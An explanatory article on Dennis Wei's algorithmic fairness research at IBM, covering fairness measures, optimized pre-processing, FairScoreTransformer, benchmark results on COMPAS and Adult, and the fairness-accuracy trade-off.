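# Dennis Wei's Work on Algorithmic Fairness and the AI Fairness 360 Toolkit

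## Who Dennis Wei is and how unfairness in classifiers is measured

Dennis Wei is a machine learning researcher at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York. He works partly on algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people and how to make that treatment more even. With colleagues at IBM and Harvard, he developed two methods for making classifiers fairer. Classifiers are programs that sort people into categories such as "likely to repay" and "unlikely to repay". Optimized pre-processing (2017) edits the data a classifier is trained on, and FairScoreTransformer (2019–2021) adjusts the probabilities a trained classifier outputs. IBM includes optimized pre-processing in AI Fairness 360, its open-source fairness library.

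Wei earned bachelor's degrees in electrical engineering and physics at MIT in 2006 and a doctorate in electrical engineering there in 2011, under Alan Oppenheim of the Digital Signal Processing Group. His thesis was on designing digital filters, which compute each output as a weighted sum of inputs. Every nonzero weight requires an arithmetic operation, so Wei and Oppenheim looked for filters with as few nonzero weights as possible whose error stayed under a fixed limit. After a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Michigan, he joined IBM, where his early papers include several on health insurance. His page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists his first fairness papers in 2017. Both of his fairness methods solve a problem similar to the filter one, changing the data or the scores as little as possible while keeping a measure of unfairness under a limit. Flavio Calmon of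 Harvard is the first author of the 2017 paper, and IBM's Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy is a co-author on both methods.

Wei is still at IBM, according to the 2026 editorial board list of TMLR, a machine learning journal, which includes fairness among his areas. He now seems to spend less time on it, though. Most of the 2025 and 2026 papers on his ACL Anthology page concern ways to explain language models, steer them or make them forget things. (The Anthology covers only computational linguistics, so he may have fairness papers elsewhere.) The exception, *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), describes a way to find the internal parts of a model that most affect a chosen quantity, such as gender bias. One of its examples begins "The technician told the customer that she". A model with the usual stereotype favours endings in which "she"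 is the customer, who pays in cash, over endings in which she is the technician, who finishes the repair. The researchers ran the sentence again with "he", copied the internal values of selected components from that run into the original one, and measured how far the preference moved. The method, which locates bias but does not remove it, again involves solving an optimization problem, in this case finding a limited set of components whose joint replacement moves the preference most.

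### How a classifier picks up bias

A classifier learns from past cases. Each case is a record of a person's features, such as income and address, and a label, which is the outcome the classifier is meant to predict. Suppose a bank has records on 100 people in each of two groups, and 60 people in group 1 and 40 in group 2 have the favourable label. A classifier that fits these records well will tend to reproduce the gap, whatever caused it.

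If a loan classifier's labels are a loan officer's past decisions, the classifier learns any prejudice the officer had as correct. If the label is repayment, the bank has it only for people to whom it lent. Wei wrote a 2021 paper, without co-authors, on this problem of "selective labels". When a group has few records, the classifier will also fit the majority's patterns and make more mistakes on everyone else.

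Deleting the protected attribute, the characteristic such as race, sex or age that defines the groups being compared, rarely makes a classifier fair, because other features carry much of the same information. In redlining, the standard historical example, US lenders refused mortgages in districts shaded red on 1930s maps, and so shut out many Black applicants without needing to ask about race.

How much deleting group membership narrows the gap depends on how well the other features reveal it. Suppose 80% of group 1 live in the north of a city and 80% of group 2 in the south, and that within each group the favourable label is equally common in both places. The north then has a favourable rate of 56% and the south 44%. A bank that ignores group membership and approves people at their district's past rate will approve about 54% of group 1 and 46% of group 2, which shrinks the gap from 20 points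 to 7. But a modern classifier has dozens of features, and if they jointly identify a person's group 95% of the time, the gap is 16 points by the same calculation. Deletion also makes the problem harder to see, because comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to each.

### Five measures of fairness

A is the protected attribute, Y is the true outcome (1 if the person would repay) and Ŷ is the classifier's decision (1 for approval). The table describes an imperfect classifier at the same bank, assuming the 60 and 40 favourable labels correctly record who would repay.

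| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved | 60 | 40 |
| Approved, would repay | 48 | 32 |
| Approved, would default | 12 | 8 |

Statistical parity means that every group receives the favourable outcome at the same rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2). Here the rates are 60% and 40%, a difference of 20 points. The disparate impact ratio, usually the lower rate divided by the higher, is 40/60, or 0.67. That fails the "80% rule", a rule of thumb from US employment guidance that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

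The difference and the ratio can give quite different impressions. Approval rates of 6% and 4% also have a ratio of 0.67, but the gap is only 2 points. The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. If a bank approves 98% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio is 0.98 for approvals and 0.5 for refusals. A ratio can also improve without anyone being better off. The bank in the table could reach 0.8 by approving 48 people in group 2, or by cutting group 1 to 50 approvals and leaving group 2 unchanged.

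Neither of these measures uses Y, so a bank could satisfy them by lending at random. Equalized odds does use Y. It requires P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) to be the same in every group, both for y = 1 (the true positive rate) and for y = 0 (the false positive rate). The bank's classifier meets the first condition because it approves 80% of the people in each group who would repay (48 of 60 and 32 of 40). It fails the second because, among people who would default, it approves 30% in group 1 (12 of 40) and 13% in group 2 (8 of 60).

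Calibration applies to scores, the probabilities that most classifiers compute before making a decision. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the outcome occurs, so that, for example, about 70% of people who score 0.7 turn out positive. Fairness researchers usually ask for this within each group. The closest equivalent in the table is the share of approved applicants who would repay, which is 80% in both groups.

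Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, proposed that similar people should receive similar treatment, whatever their group. Formally, the difference between two people's treatment, D(M(x), M(x′)), may not exceed the distance between the people, d(x, x′). This distance is difficult to define because somebody has to decide, for example, whether two years of missing work history separate two applicants by a little or a lot, and that decision can bring in the bias the condition was meant to exclude.

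When groups differ in how often the predicted outcome actually occurs and the classifier makes mistakes, equal error rates lead to unequal approval rates. An approval, or a given score, also corresponds to a different probability of the outcome in each group. Correcting either problem makes the error rates unequal again, and a correction that changes decisions for only some people near the cutoff can treat two almost identical applicants differently.

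Suppose the bank equalizes the odds by holding both groups to a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. It now approves 56 people in group 1 and 44 in group 2, so statistical parity still fails. Of those approved, 86% would repay in group 1 and 73% in group 2, so an approval no longer means the same thing in both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a version of this conflict in a 2017 paper, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently proved another. Even a perfect classifier, which satisfies equalized odds, would violate statistical parity because it would approve 60 people in group 1 and 40 in group 2.

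So someone has to choose a measure, and the choice depends largely on how far they trust the labels. Equalized odds and calibration both assume that Y is correct. If the 40% for group 2 is the result of past discrimination, a classifier can satisfy either measure and still pass that discrimination on, which is the best argument for statistical parity. If the 40% is accurate, parity means refusing people who would repay or lending to people who would default, and a default hurts the borrower too.

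### The legal standing of the 80% rule

The 0.8 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, a group's hiring rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. An employer can still defend its hiring procedure by showing that it is job-related.

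That legal basis is now uncertain. In an opinion of 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. In SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, the employment lawyer Christopher Patrick pointed out that the guidelines nonetheless remain codified and that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. According to National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but no final rule had appeared when the article was written. According to the same article, the commission said that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines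 in their own way. Whatever happens to the regulation, 0.8 is a convention in fairness research, and a system that scores 0.81 meets it but may still fail every other measure above.

### Where someone can intervene

Researchers sort bias-reduction methods by the stage at which they act. In practice the choice often comes down to who has access to what.

Pre-processing changes the training data. It suits an organisation that releases data for others to use, such as a public agency, because it requires no control over the algorithm later run on the data. Without that control, however, the organisation can make the data fairer by some measure but cannot guarantee what a classifier trained on it will do.

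In-processing changes the learning algorithm, typically by adding a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that training minimizes. The developer can then trade accuracy against fairness directly. Only someone who can run the training can use in-processing, and a technique written for one kind of model may not work for another.

Post-processing changes a model's output without changing the model. A hospital or bank that buys scores from a vendor may have no other choice. In a 2022 paper, Baldini, Wei and colleagues applied two post-processing methods built for tabular data to pretrained language models that classify toxic text, and improved their fairness. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) extends post-processing to closed language models, whose inner workings outsiders cannot modify. However, many post-processing methods require each person's group at the time of decision, and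 using it to set different cutoffs for different groups can be legally risky.

### Two standard test beds

Wei and his colleagues tested both of their methods on two datasets widely used in fairness research. One comes from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, matched them with later arrests, and published the data. It found that the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that a high score meant about the same for both groups, since 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants with such scores did reoffend. Both sets of figures are correct. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants,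 and the dispute is an example of the conflict between equal error rates and scores that mean the same for each group.

The COMPAS dataset has serious faults as a test bed. The label records arrests, so heavier policing of a neighbourhood looks the same as more crime there. The economist Matias Barenstein also found in 2019 that ProPublica, when processing the data, had mistakenly kept some reoffenders who should have fallen outside the two-year window, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%.

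The Adult dataset has 48,842 records from the 1994 US census database, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women do, a ratio of roughly 0.36, which is a much larger disparity than in the bank example. No institution uses this prediction to make decisions, and the $50,000 threshold is arbitrary. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Frances Ding, Moritz Hardt and colleagues showed that $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of income overall but the 89th among women, and that moving the threshold changes how large the disparities look and how much accuracy a fairness method appears to lose. They also built replacement datasets from newer census surveys. Results on Adult are therefore useful mainly for comparing methods on the same data, and are little help in predicting how those methods would perform in a bank.

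## Editing the training data with optimized pre-processing

Optimized pre-processing produces an edited copy of a dataset of past cases in which every group has nearly the same rate of favourable outcomes. Calmon, Wei and colleagues introduced it in *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, a 2017 paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Other researchers had tried to reduce bias by reweighting or altering records. Calmon and colleagues treated the choice of edits as a single optimization problem, with an explicit limit on how far each person's record may change.

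### The optimization problem

The input is the joint distribution of the protected attribute A, the features X and the label Y, estimated by counting how often each combination occurs in the training data. Every feature must be categorical, so a user has to group ages into decades, for example. The label has two values, and A can combine several attributes, such as race and sex.

The output is a randomized mapping, p(x′, y′ | a, x, y), where x′ and y′ are the edited features and label. For each combination of original values, it gives the probability of every possible new record. A woman in her thirties who was refused a loan might keep her record with probability 0.9 and have the refusal changed to an approval with probability 0.1. The software draws each person's new record from these probabilities and leaves A unchanged.

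The method searches for the mapping that minimizes Δ, which measures how much the edited distribution of features and labels differs from the original. This is meant to keep a classifier trained on the edited data similar to one trained on the original data. The mapping must also satisfy two constraints.

The discrimination limit compares the groups' rates for each label using J(p, q) = |p/q − 1|, which must not exceed ε for any pair of groups. If ε is 0.1, no group's rate can be more than 10% higher than another's. The 80% rule corresponds to an ε of 0.25 for approvals, but the limit also applies to refusals, which makes it stricter. Calmon and colleagues warned that it may be too strict when rates are low, because a small gap then gives a large ratio.

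To limit distortion, the user assigns a penalty δ to every possible change. An infinite penalty rules a change out. For each combination of a, x and y, the user also sets a limit c on the expected penalty, E[δ((x, y), (X′, Y′)) | a, x, y]. Because the limit applies to each combination separately, the method cannot offset large changes to the records of a few unusual people with small changes to everyone else's.

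Without the distortion limit, replacing everyone's record with a random draw from the whole dataset would solve the problem perfectly. The overall distribution would stay the same, so Δ would be zero, and every group would have the same rates. But the result would be useless because a person's new record would have nothing to do with that person.

The problem is convex for suitable choices of Δ and J, so standard software can find the globally best solution. The edited distribution and the group rates are both weighted sums of the mapping's probabilities, so the discrimination limit reduces to linear inequalities of the form p ≤ (1 + ε)q. The distortion limit is linear whatever penalties the user picks. Δ must itself be convex, as are two common measures, total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions) and KL divergence.

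### A worked example

In the bank example from the previous section, 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 have the favourable label. Here ε is 0.1, the method may change only labels, and each change has a penalty of 1. The expected penalty is then the probability that a person's label changes, which may be at most c. To bring the groups as close together as possible, the method changes favourable labels in group 1 and unfavourable ones in group 2.

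| Budget c | Group 1 rate | Group 2 rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 1.50 |
| 0.10 | 54% | 46% | 1.17 |
| 0.127 | 52.4% | 47.6% | 1.10 |
| 0.167 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

At c = 0.10 the ratio is still above 1.10, so no mapping satisfies both limits. A solution first appears at about c = 0.127, where 0.6(1 − c) = 1.1(0.4 + 0.6c). With 100 people in each group, about eight in group 1 lose a favourable label and about eight in group 2 gain one. Δ pools the groups, and the total number of favourable labels is unchanged, so Δ is zero if one ignores the features, even though favourable labels have shifted from group 1 to group 2.

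If the bank prefers not to take a favourable label away from anyone, c must be at least 0.267. At that value, group 2's approval rate rises to 56% and group 1's stays at 60%. These rates are well within the limit, but the refusal rates, 44% and 40%, only just meet it.

### Editing the records of new applicants

The classifier learns from edited features, so the bank must edit a new applicant's features too. The mapping depends on the label, however, and nobody yet knows whether the applicant will repay. The method gets round this by averaging over the two possible labels:

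p(x′ | a, x) = Σ p(x′, y′ | a, x, y) p(y | a, x), summed over y and y′.

If 70% of similar people in the training data repaid, the repayers' edits get a weight of 0.7 and the defaulters' edits get 0.3. The distortion limit, c, still holds if it is the same for both labels. Otherwise, the new limit is the average of the two labels' limits, weighted by 0.7 and 0.3.

Because the edits are random, two identical applicants can end up with different features and perhaps different decisions. The bank also needs to know each applicant's group to edit the features and, in the standard version, to make the prediction. Calmon and colleagues acknowledged that this might count as disparate treatment, the explicit use of a protected attribute in a decision, but argued that the purpose and effect of using the attribute were to reduce unequal outcomes.

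The discrimination limit carries over to a classifier's predictions only if the classifier may use A, and then only to the extent that it reproduces the patterns in the edited data. An earlier version of the paper, *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017), also proposed requiring the edited label to depend on the group only through the edited features. This makes the problem non-convex. One workaround is to keep the original relationship between features and labels and edit only the features. The bank can then keep using a classifier trained on the original data, but the problem may have no solution. Another workaround is to alternate between optimizing the features and the labels, which may not find the best mapping.

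### The 2017 experiments

Calmon and colleagues tested the method on 7,214 COMPAS records and 32,561 Adult records. For COMPAS, they used charge severity, number of prior crimes and age category to predict reoffending, with race as the protected attribute. For Adult, they used age and education to predict income, with sex as the protected attribute. They tried ε values of 0.05 and 0.1 and trained logistic regression and random forests on the edited data. They evaluated both models with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set.

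Wei and his colleagues chose the penalties by hand. On the COMPAS dataset, moving someone to a neighbouring category of age or prior crimes carried a penalty of 1, and changing "reoffended" to "did not reoffend" carried a penalty of 2. The penalty was 10,000 for larger jumps in age or prior crimes and for changing "did not reoffend" to "reoffended". The budget was 0.4 for Black defendants and 0.3 for white defendants. On the Adult dataset, they limited the probability of certain changes directly. For example, the probability of lowering someone's income while leaving their age unchanged and adding at most one year of education could be no more than 0.1, and the method could never lower anyone's education.

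Calmon and colleagues compared optimized pre-processing with leaving the data unchanged, with deleting A, and with "learning fair representations" (LFR), a 2013 method by Richard Zemel and colleagues that represents each person as a mixture of a few prototypes. No code for LFR was available, so Calmon's team wrote their own and used the settings Zemel's team recommended.

Optimized pre-processing brought discrimination, measured as J between the groups' average predictions, close to the chosen ε on both datasets. Deleting A reduced discrimination substantially on Adult but left much of it on COMPAS. Optimized pre-processing also lowered AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. On COMPAS, it lowered AUC more than LFR did. The AUC values appear only as points on charts, whose axes run from roughly 0.65 to 0.72 for COMPAS and 0.74 to 0.82 for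 Adult, so the losses were at most several hundredths.

On Adult, LFR reduced discrimination only slightly. Other settings could reduce it much further, but with a large loss of AUC. Calmon and colleagues did not claim to outperform LFR, since adjusting either method gives different results. They suggested that their method lost more AUC on COMPAS because it has to keep the original features and stay within the distortion limit, whereas LFR can create new features. They claimed direct control of discrimination through ε and explicit protection for individuals as advantages of their method.

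The earlier version of the paper shows what the edits did to the COMPAS data when race and sex were both protected and ε was 0.1.

| Group | Recorded as reoffending, original | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

Because the penalties nearly prohibited changing anyone into a reoffender, the method could only lower the higher rates until they were within 10% of white women's. In the edited data, about a third of the Black men who had reoffended appear as people who did not. This change could be a correction or a falsification, depending on how much of the original gap came from policing, which cannot be determined from the data. The authors said they were demonstrating technical feasibility and did not comment on the social questions.

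### What the reviewers objected to

NeurIPS published four reviews of *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*. They were mostly favourable, although two reviewers each thought LFR had done better on one of the datasets. Two also complained that LFR was untuned, so the comparison did not show either method at its best. One reviewer thought the losses in AUC were large enough to question the method's practical use, whereas the paper's abstract describes the loss as small.

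The most serious technical objection concerned the amount of data the method needs. It has to estimate the share of records with each combination of protected attribute, features and label, and the number of combinations, m, grows exponentially with the number of features. A reviewer pointed out that the error bound in the submitted paper did not show m explicitly. The published bound does, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to √((m/n) log(1 + n/m)), where n is the number of records. The paper also says that users may need to reduce the number of features first.

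On COMPAS, m is only about 72 (two races, three age groups, two charge levels, three levels of prior crimes and two labels), which leaves about 100 records per combination. Ten more yes/no features would raise m to 73,728, about ten times the number of records. The mapping would grow from about 2,600 probabilities to 2.7 billion. Wei and colleagues' later work on scores avoids this difficulty, because under some fairness measures the features don't need editing.

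Reviewers also asked how to choose the distortion penalties, which must be set anew for each dataset. The authors give little guidance in the published paper. They say that they chose values that seemed reasonable to them, without trying to optimize the results, and that practitioners can choose their own. This is a weakness because the penalties determine whose records change and how. But any method that edits records involves such choices, and with this one people can at least inspect them.

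The discrimination and distortion limits can also conflict, as in the bank example. In the earlier version's COMPAS experiment, with c at 0.25, no solution existed below an ε of about 0.2, while above about 0.6 the original data already met the limit. One reviewer objected that only the supplement acknowledged this, and the published paper now mentions it in a sentence. Calmon and colleagues explain in a tutorial note that their code first checks whether a solution exists. If none does, the user has to accept more discrimination or more distortion.

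Another reviewer noted that a limit on expected distortion still allows extreme changes to a few people's data. A strong loan applicant's features could, with low probability, be changed drastically. With a penalty of 10,000 for large changes and a distortion budget of 0.4, as on COMPAS, the probability of such a change is at most 1 in 25,000. An infinite penalty reduces it to zero. This protection depends on which changes the user lists as unacceptable.

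### The 2018 journal version

The same five authors published an extended version, *Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2018), in an IEEE signal processing journal. Like the conference paper, it covers convexity and the effects of limited data. According to its abstract, it also connects discrimination to estimation, a link that appeared in the April 2017 version but not in the main text of the conference paper.

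If the outcome helps someone guess a person's group, outcomes must be unequal between groups. Suppose the best guess of A from Y is right more than 1 + ε times as often as the best guess without Y. Then, for any common target rate, J between at least one group's rate and the target must exceed ε. In the bank example, guessing without the label is right 50% of the time. Guessing "group 1" for favourable labels and "group 2" for unfavourable ones is right 60% of the time, or 1.2 times as often, so at least one group's rate must differ from any common target by 20% or more. An auditor can therefore look for discrimination by training a model to predict the protected attribute from decisions.

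### Independent tests

*Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2021) is the most informative independent test, comparing 18 variants of fairness methods. The researchers trained logistic regression on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. The table gives accuracy followed by the disparate impact ratio of the predictions, averaged over five folds. The version of reweighing used here resamples records to make the label independent of the group. The disparate impact remover shifts each feature so that its distribution is similar in every group.

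| | No correction | Optimized pre-processing | Reweighing | Disparate impact remover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.84 / 0.27 | 0.75 / 0.89 | 0.77 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.80 |
| COMPAS | 0.68 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.78 | 0.61 / 0.94 | 0.63 / 0.82 |
| German Credit | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.99 | 0.72 / 0.96 | 0.73 / 0.93 |

Optimized pre-processing did best of the three corrections on German Credit. On COMPAS it kept the most accuracy but had the lowest ratio, just under 0.8. On Adult, the classifier trained on edited data was slightly less accurate than a program that predicted a low income for everybody, which would be right about 76% of the time because that share of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less. Such a program would find no high earners, while the classifier found 49% of them, compared with 56% without correction.

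Islam and colleagues also found that the method was slow and scaled very poorly as they added features, as the growth in combinations would suggest. They then deliberately introduced errors into the COMPAS training data, affecting half of the African-American defendants' records and a tenth of the others'. Optimized pre-processing was one of the two methods that lost the least fairness on the measure each one targets.

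In a newer benchmark, *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) measured the disparate impact ratio in the edited data itself. Optimized pre-processing raised it from 0.360 to 0.816 on Adult, from 0.788 to 0.906 on COMPAS and from 0.897 to 0.927 on German Credit. Reweighing reached 1.000 on all three, as it is designed to, without altering any records. LFR also reached a perfect ratio on German Credit, but it did so by giving everyone the favourable label, which made the data useless.

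Oldfield and colleagues concluded that reweighing and optimized pre-processing both offered "controlled and practical improvements". But they report trained-classifier results only for reweighing, so their paper doesn't show how much optimized pre-processing reduces accuracy.

Two papers from 2026 give the method less attention. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* still lists it among optimization-based approaches, alongside later ones that use optimal transport, which maps one distribution onto another with as little change as possible. The benchmark *Where to Intervene?*, which tests fairness methods on privacy-protecting synthetic data, leaves it out and uses reweighing, disparate impact remover and LFR as its pre-processing methods.

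## Adjusting predicted scores and the cost in accuracy

FairScoreTransformer (FST) edits only one number per person, the predicted probability or score. Optimized pre-processing is unworkable with more than a few features because it edits whole records. Wei, Natesan Ramamurthy and Calmon introduced FST in *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification* (2020), a paper at the machine learning conference AISTATS. Their journal article, *Optimized Score Transformation for Consistent Fair Classification* (2021), extends the method and adds guarantees about how it behaves on a limited sample. Wei is first author of both.

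The method focuses on scores because many organisations use them without a fixed cutoff. A hospital may want a patient's risk of stroke as a number. A hiring manager may weigh a candidate's predicted chance of success against interview reports. A developer who cannot control how the manager weighs the two can still control the score.

### How the scores change

Let r be a person's original score and r′ the adjusted one. FST minimizes the average cross-entropy, −r log r′ − (1 − r) log(1 − r′), which is lowest when r′ equals r and rises as the two move apart. The adjusted scores must also meet a fairness limit. Under mean score parity, each group's average score must be within ε of the overall average. The alternative, a version of equalized odds for scores, applies the same limit separately among people with positive outcomes and people with negative outcomes.

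The best adjusted score has an exact formula:

r* = [1 + μ − √((1 + μ)² − 4rμ)] / (2μ), with r* = r when μ = 0.

A positive μ lowers the score, a negative μ raises it, and a μ further from zero changes it more. The formula comes from setting a derivative to zero, which gives r/r* − (1 − r)/(1 − r*) = μ. People with the same μ keep their ranking relative to each other, but people with different values of μ can change places.

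For mean score parity, μ is a sum over the groups:

μ(x) = Σ λₐ [P(A = a | x) / P(A = a) − 1].

FST has to find one λ for each group. If a bank knows each applicant's group, everyone in a group gets the same μ. If it doesn't, FST estimates the probability of membership from the other features. With two groups of equal size and the same λs, an applicant who is 80% likely to belong to group 1 gets 60% of that group's full adjustment, and one who is 50% likely gets none. Wei and colleagues intended estimating membership for settings where the law forbids explicit use of A, but a court may or may not accept inferring A instead.

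In practice, a user takes four steps:

1. Estimate r with any classifier that outputs probabilities, or take scores from an existing one. If A will be unknown at the time of decision, train a second classifier to predict it.
2. Find the λs by solving a convex problem with one unknown per group, or two per group for the equalized-odds version.
3. Compute μ and r* for each person.
4. Use r* directly, turn it into decisions with the cutoff that was most accurate on the training data, or reweight the training data.

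Wei and colleagues solve the convex problem with an algorithm that alternates between finding a μ for each record separately and finding the λs that best fit all the μs. The time per round grows in proportion to the number of records and, once the scores are available, doesn't depend on the number of features.

Reweighting turns FST into a pre-processing method. Each record appears twice in the new data, once with the positive label and weight r*, and once with the negative label and weight 1 − r*. Someone else can then train an ordinary classifier on the data, and its scores should approximate r*.

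### Equal averages and unequal decisions

Suppose two groups are the same size, and everyone in group 1 scores 0.6 while everyone in group 2 scores 0.4. The overall average is 0.5.

| Limit ε | μ in groups 1 and 2 | Adjusted scores | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 and 0 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.673 |
| 0.05 | 0.202 and −0.202 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.678 |
| 0 | 0.4 and −0.4 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 |

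Closing half the gap raises cross-entropy by only a quarter as much as closing all of it. But if the fairness limit ε is 0.05 and the bank approves everyone who scores above 0.5, the adjusted scores meet the limit without changing any decisions. The bank still accepts everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2.

Applying a cutoff c to the adjusted score means approving people for whom r − c(1 − c)μ exceeds c. In the example, the equivalent cutoffs on the original score are about 0.55 for group 1 and 0.45 for group 2. Real scores are more spread out, so shifting the cutoffs by 0.05 would change some decisions. The number changed depends on how many people have scores near the cutoffs.

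The adjusted scores are also no longer calibrated within each group. If the original scores were accurate, 60% of the people in group 1 will repay, but their adjusted score is 0.55. FST is not designed to preserve calibration, so a loan officer who reads 0.55 as a probability of repayment will underestimate group 1 and overestimate group 2.

### Why editing the features as well gains nothing

FST's objective depends only on the original and adjusted scores, and its fairness limits depend only on A, Y and the adjusted scores. Replacing people's features while keeping the same adjusted scores would change neither the cross-entropy nor any group average, so it could not improve the result by FST's measures. A data publisher who also wants the features to reveal less about group membership would still have to edit them.

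Optimized pre-processing edits features, but Wei and colleagues found that it could handle only about five, and their datasets had 10 to 41. They therefore compared it with FST on a reduced version of the Adult dataset, where it was not competitive. They could not get reasonable results from it on the other datasets.

### Tests against ten other methods

Wei and colleagues tested their method on the AI Fairness 360 versions of Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and MEPS, a US medical survey with 15,830 records. They split each dataset at random ten times, using 75% of records for training and 25% for testing. Their base classifiers were logistic regression and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. They compared their method with three pre-processing, three post-processing and four in-processing methods. They judged scores by AUC and the Brier score, which is the average squared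 difference between score and outcome, and decisions by accuracy.

In tests of fairness and performance on scores, FST used as post-processing matched or beat every other method, with a few slight exceptions such as gradient boosting on MEPS. It also reached smaller gaps between groups than the others, especially on the equalized-odds measure. On decisions, it was usually close to the best method and sometimes the best. As in the bank example, however, some other methods could reduce the gaps in decisions further, particularly on Adult.

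The strongest competing method was the reductions method of Alekh Agarwal and colleagues (2018), which retrains a classifier repeatedly while changing the weight given to different errors. It needed nearly 30 training runs on average, while FST needed one. It also produces a random mixture of classifiers, so an applicant's result can depend on chance. When the researchers withheld A at decision time, reductions sometimes had slightly better AUC and accuracy than FST on Adult. On COMPAS, all the methods performed similarly.

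The reweighting version of FST was less reliable. It was among the best methods on COMPAS with logistic regression, but it did worse on Adult and MEPS with gradient boosting, probably because the second classifier only approximates the adjusted scores. In another test, the researchers divided Adult into four groups by race and sex. Fitting the λs on the test records gave better results for equalized odds than fitting them on the training records. Fitting on the test records is legitimate because it does not use outcomes, but it requires applicants to arrive in batches.

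The comparison with ten rival methods is somewhat narrower than it sounds. Seven appear in the main charts, and the other three needed separate tests. One failed to converge on nine of the ten COMPAS training sets when race was the protected attribute, and the nonlinear version of another had not finished running on the Adult dataset after 24 hours. The German Credit dataset was too small to show differences between the methods.

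Wei and colleagues acknowledge that FST depends on well-calibrated scores, that applying a cutoff can undo the fairness of the scores, and that the adjustment may fail if the population changes after training. They proved that if A is known and the original scores approach the true probabilities as the data grow, the adjusted scores come to satisfy the fairness limit and to be the best scores that do. Their guarantee for limited samples is very loose. With two equal groups, 45,000 records and an ε of 0.05, it allows a group's average to miss the limit by more than 0.4, when the largest possible distance between a group's average and the overall average is 0.5. The experiments are much better evidence than this guarantee that FST works on datasets of this size.

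### Whether fairness has to cost accuracy

Both of Wei's methods usually lose some accuracy on the data at hand, and fairness researchers tend to take such a loss for granted. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, argued that the loss arises because researchers measure accuracy on biased data. Sanghamitra Dutta did the work as an intern at IBM, and the paper appeared at ICML in 2020. It focuses on equal opportunity, the part of equalized odds that requires equal true positive rates.

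Their numerical example is an exam taken by two groups, each half qualified and half unqualified. In the advantaged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people average 4. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4, so the exam separates the two kinds of people less well. Every distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 1, which gives these error rates:

| Group and cutoff | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people accepted | Overall error |
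|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, most accurate cutoff (2.0) | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Disadvantaged, most accurate cutoff (2.5) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Disadvantaged, equal-opportunity cutoff (2.0) | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |

Lowering the disadvantaged group's cutoff to 2.0 gives qualified people in both groups the same chance of passing, but raises that group's overall error from 6.7% to 9.1%. Raising the advantaged group's cutoff instead would make the exam less accurate for the advantaged group. Dutta and colleagues proved a general version of this tradeoff using Chernoff information, a measure of how well the features separate positive from negative cases. If Chernoff information differs between groups, the most accurate classifiers violate equal opportunity, and enforcing equal opportunity reduces accuracy for at least one group.

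They then proved that one can always construct "ideal" data on which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. In the exam example, the ideal data give unqualified people in the disadvantaged group an average of 0 instead of 1. A cutoff of 2.0 is then best for both groups, with an error of 2.3%, so there is no longer a trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

The argument assumes that people have true abilities that nobody observes directly, and that a classifier with access to them would be both fair and as accurate as possible. It also assumes that the labels are correct and only the features are distorted. The theory therefore does not cover labels that record a loan officer's prejudiced decisions, and such labels are one of the main reasons to distrust a dataset.

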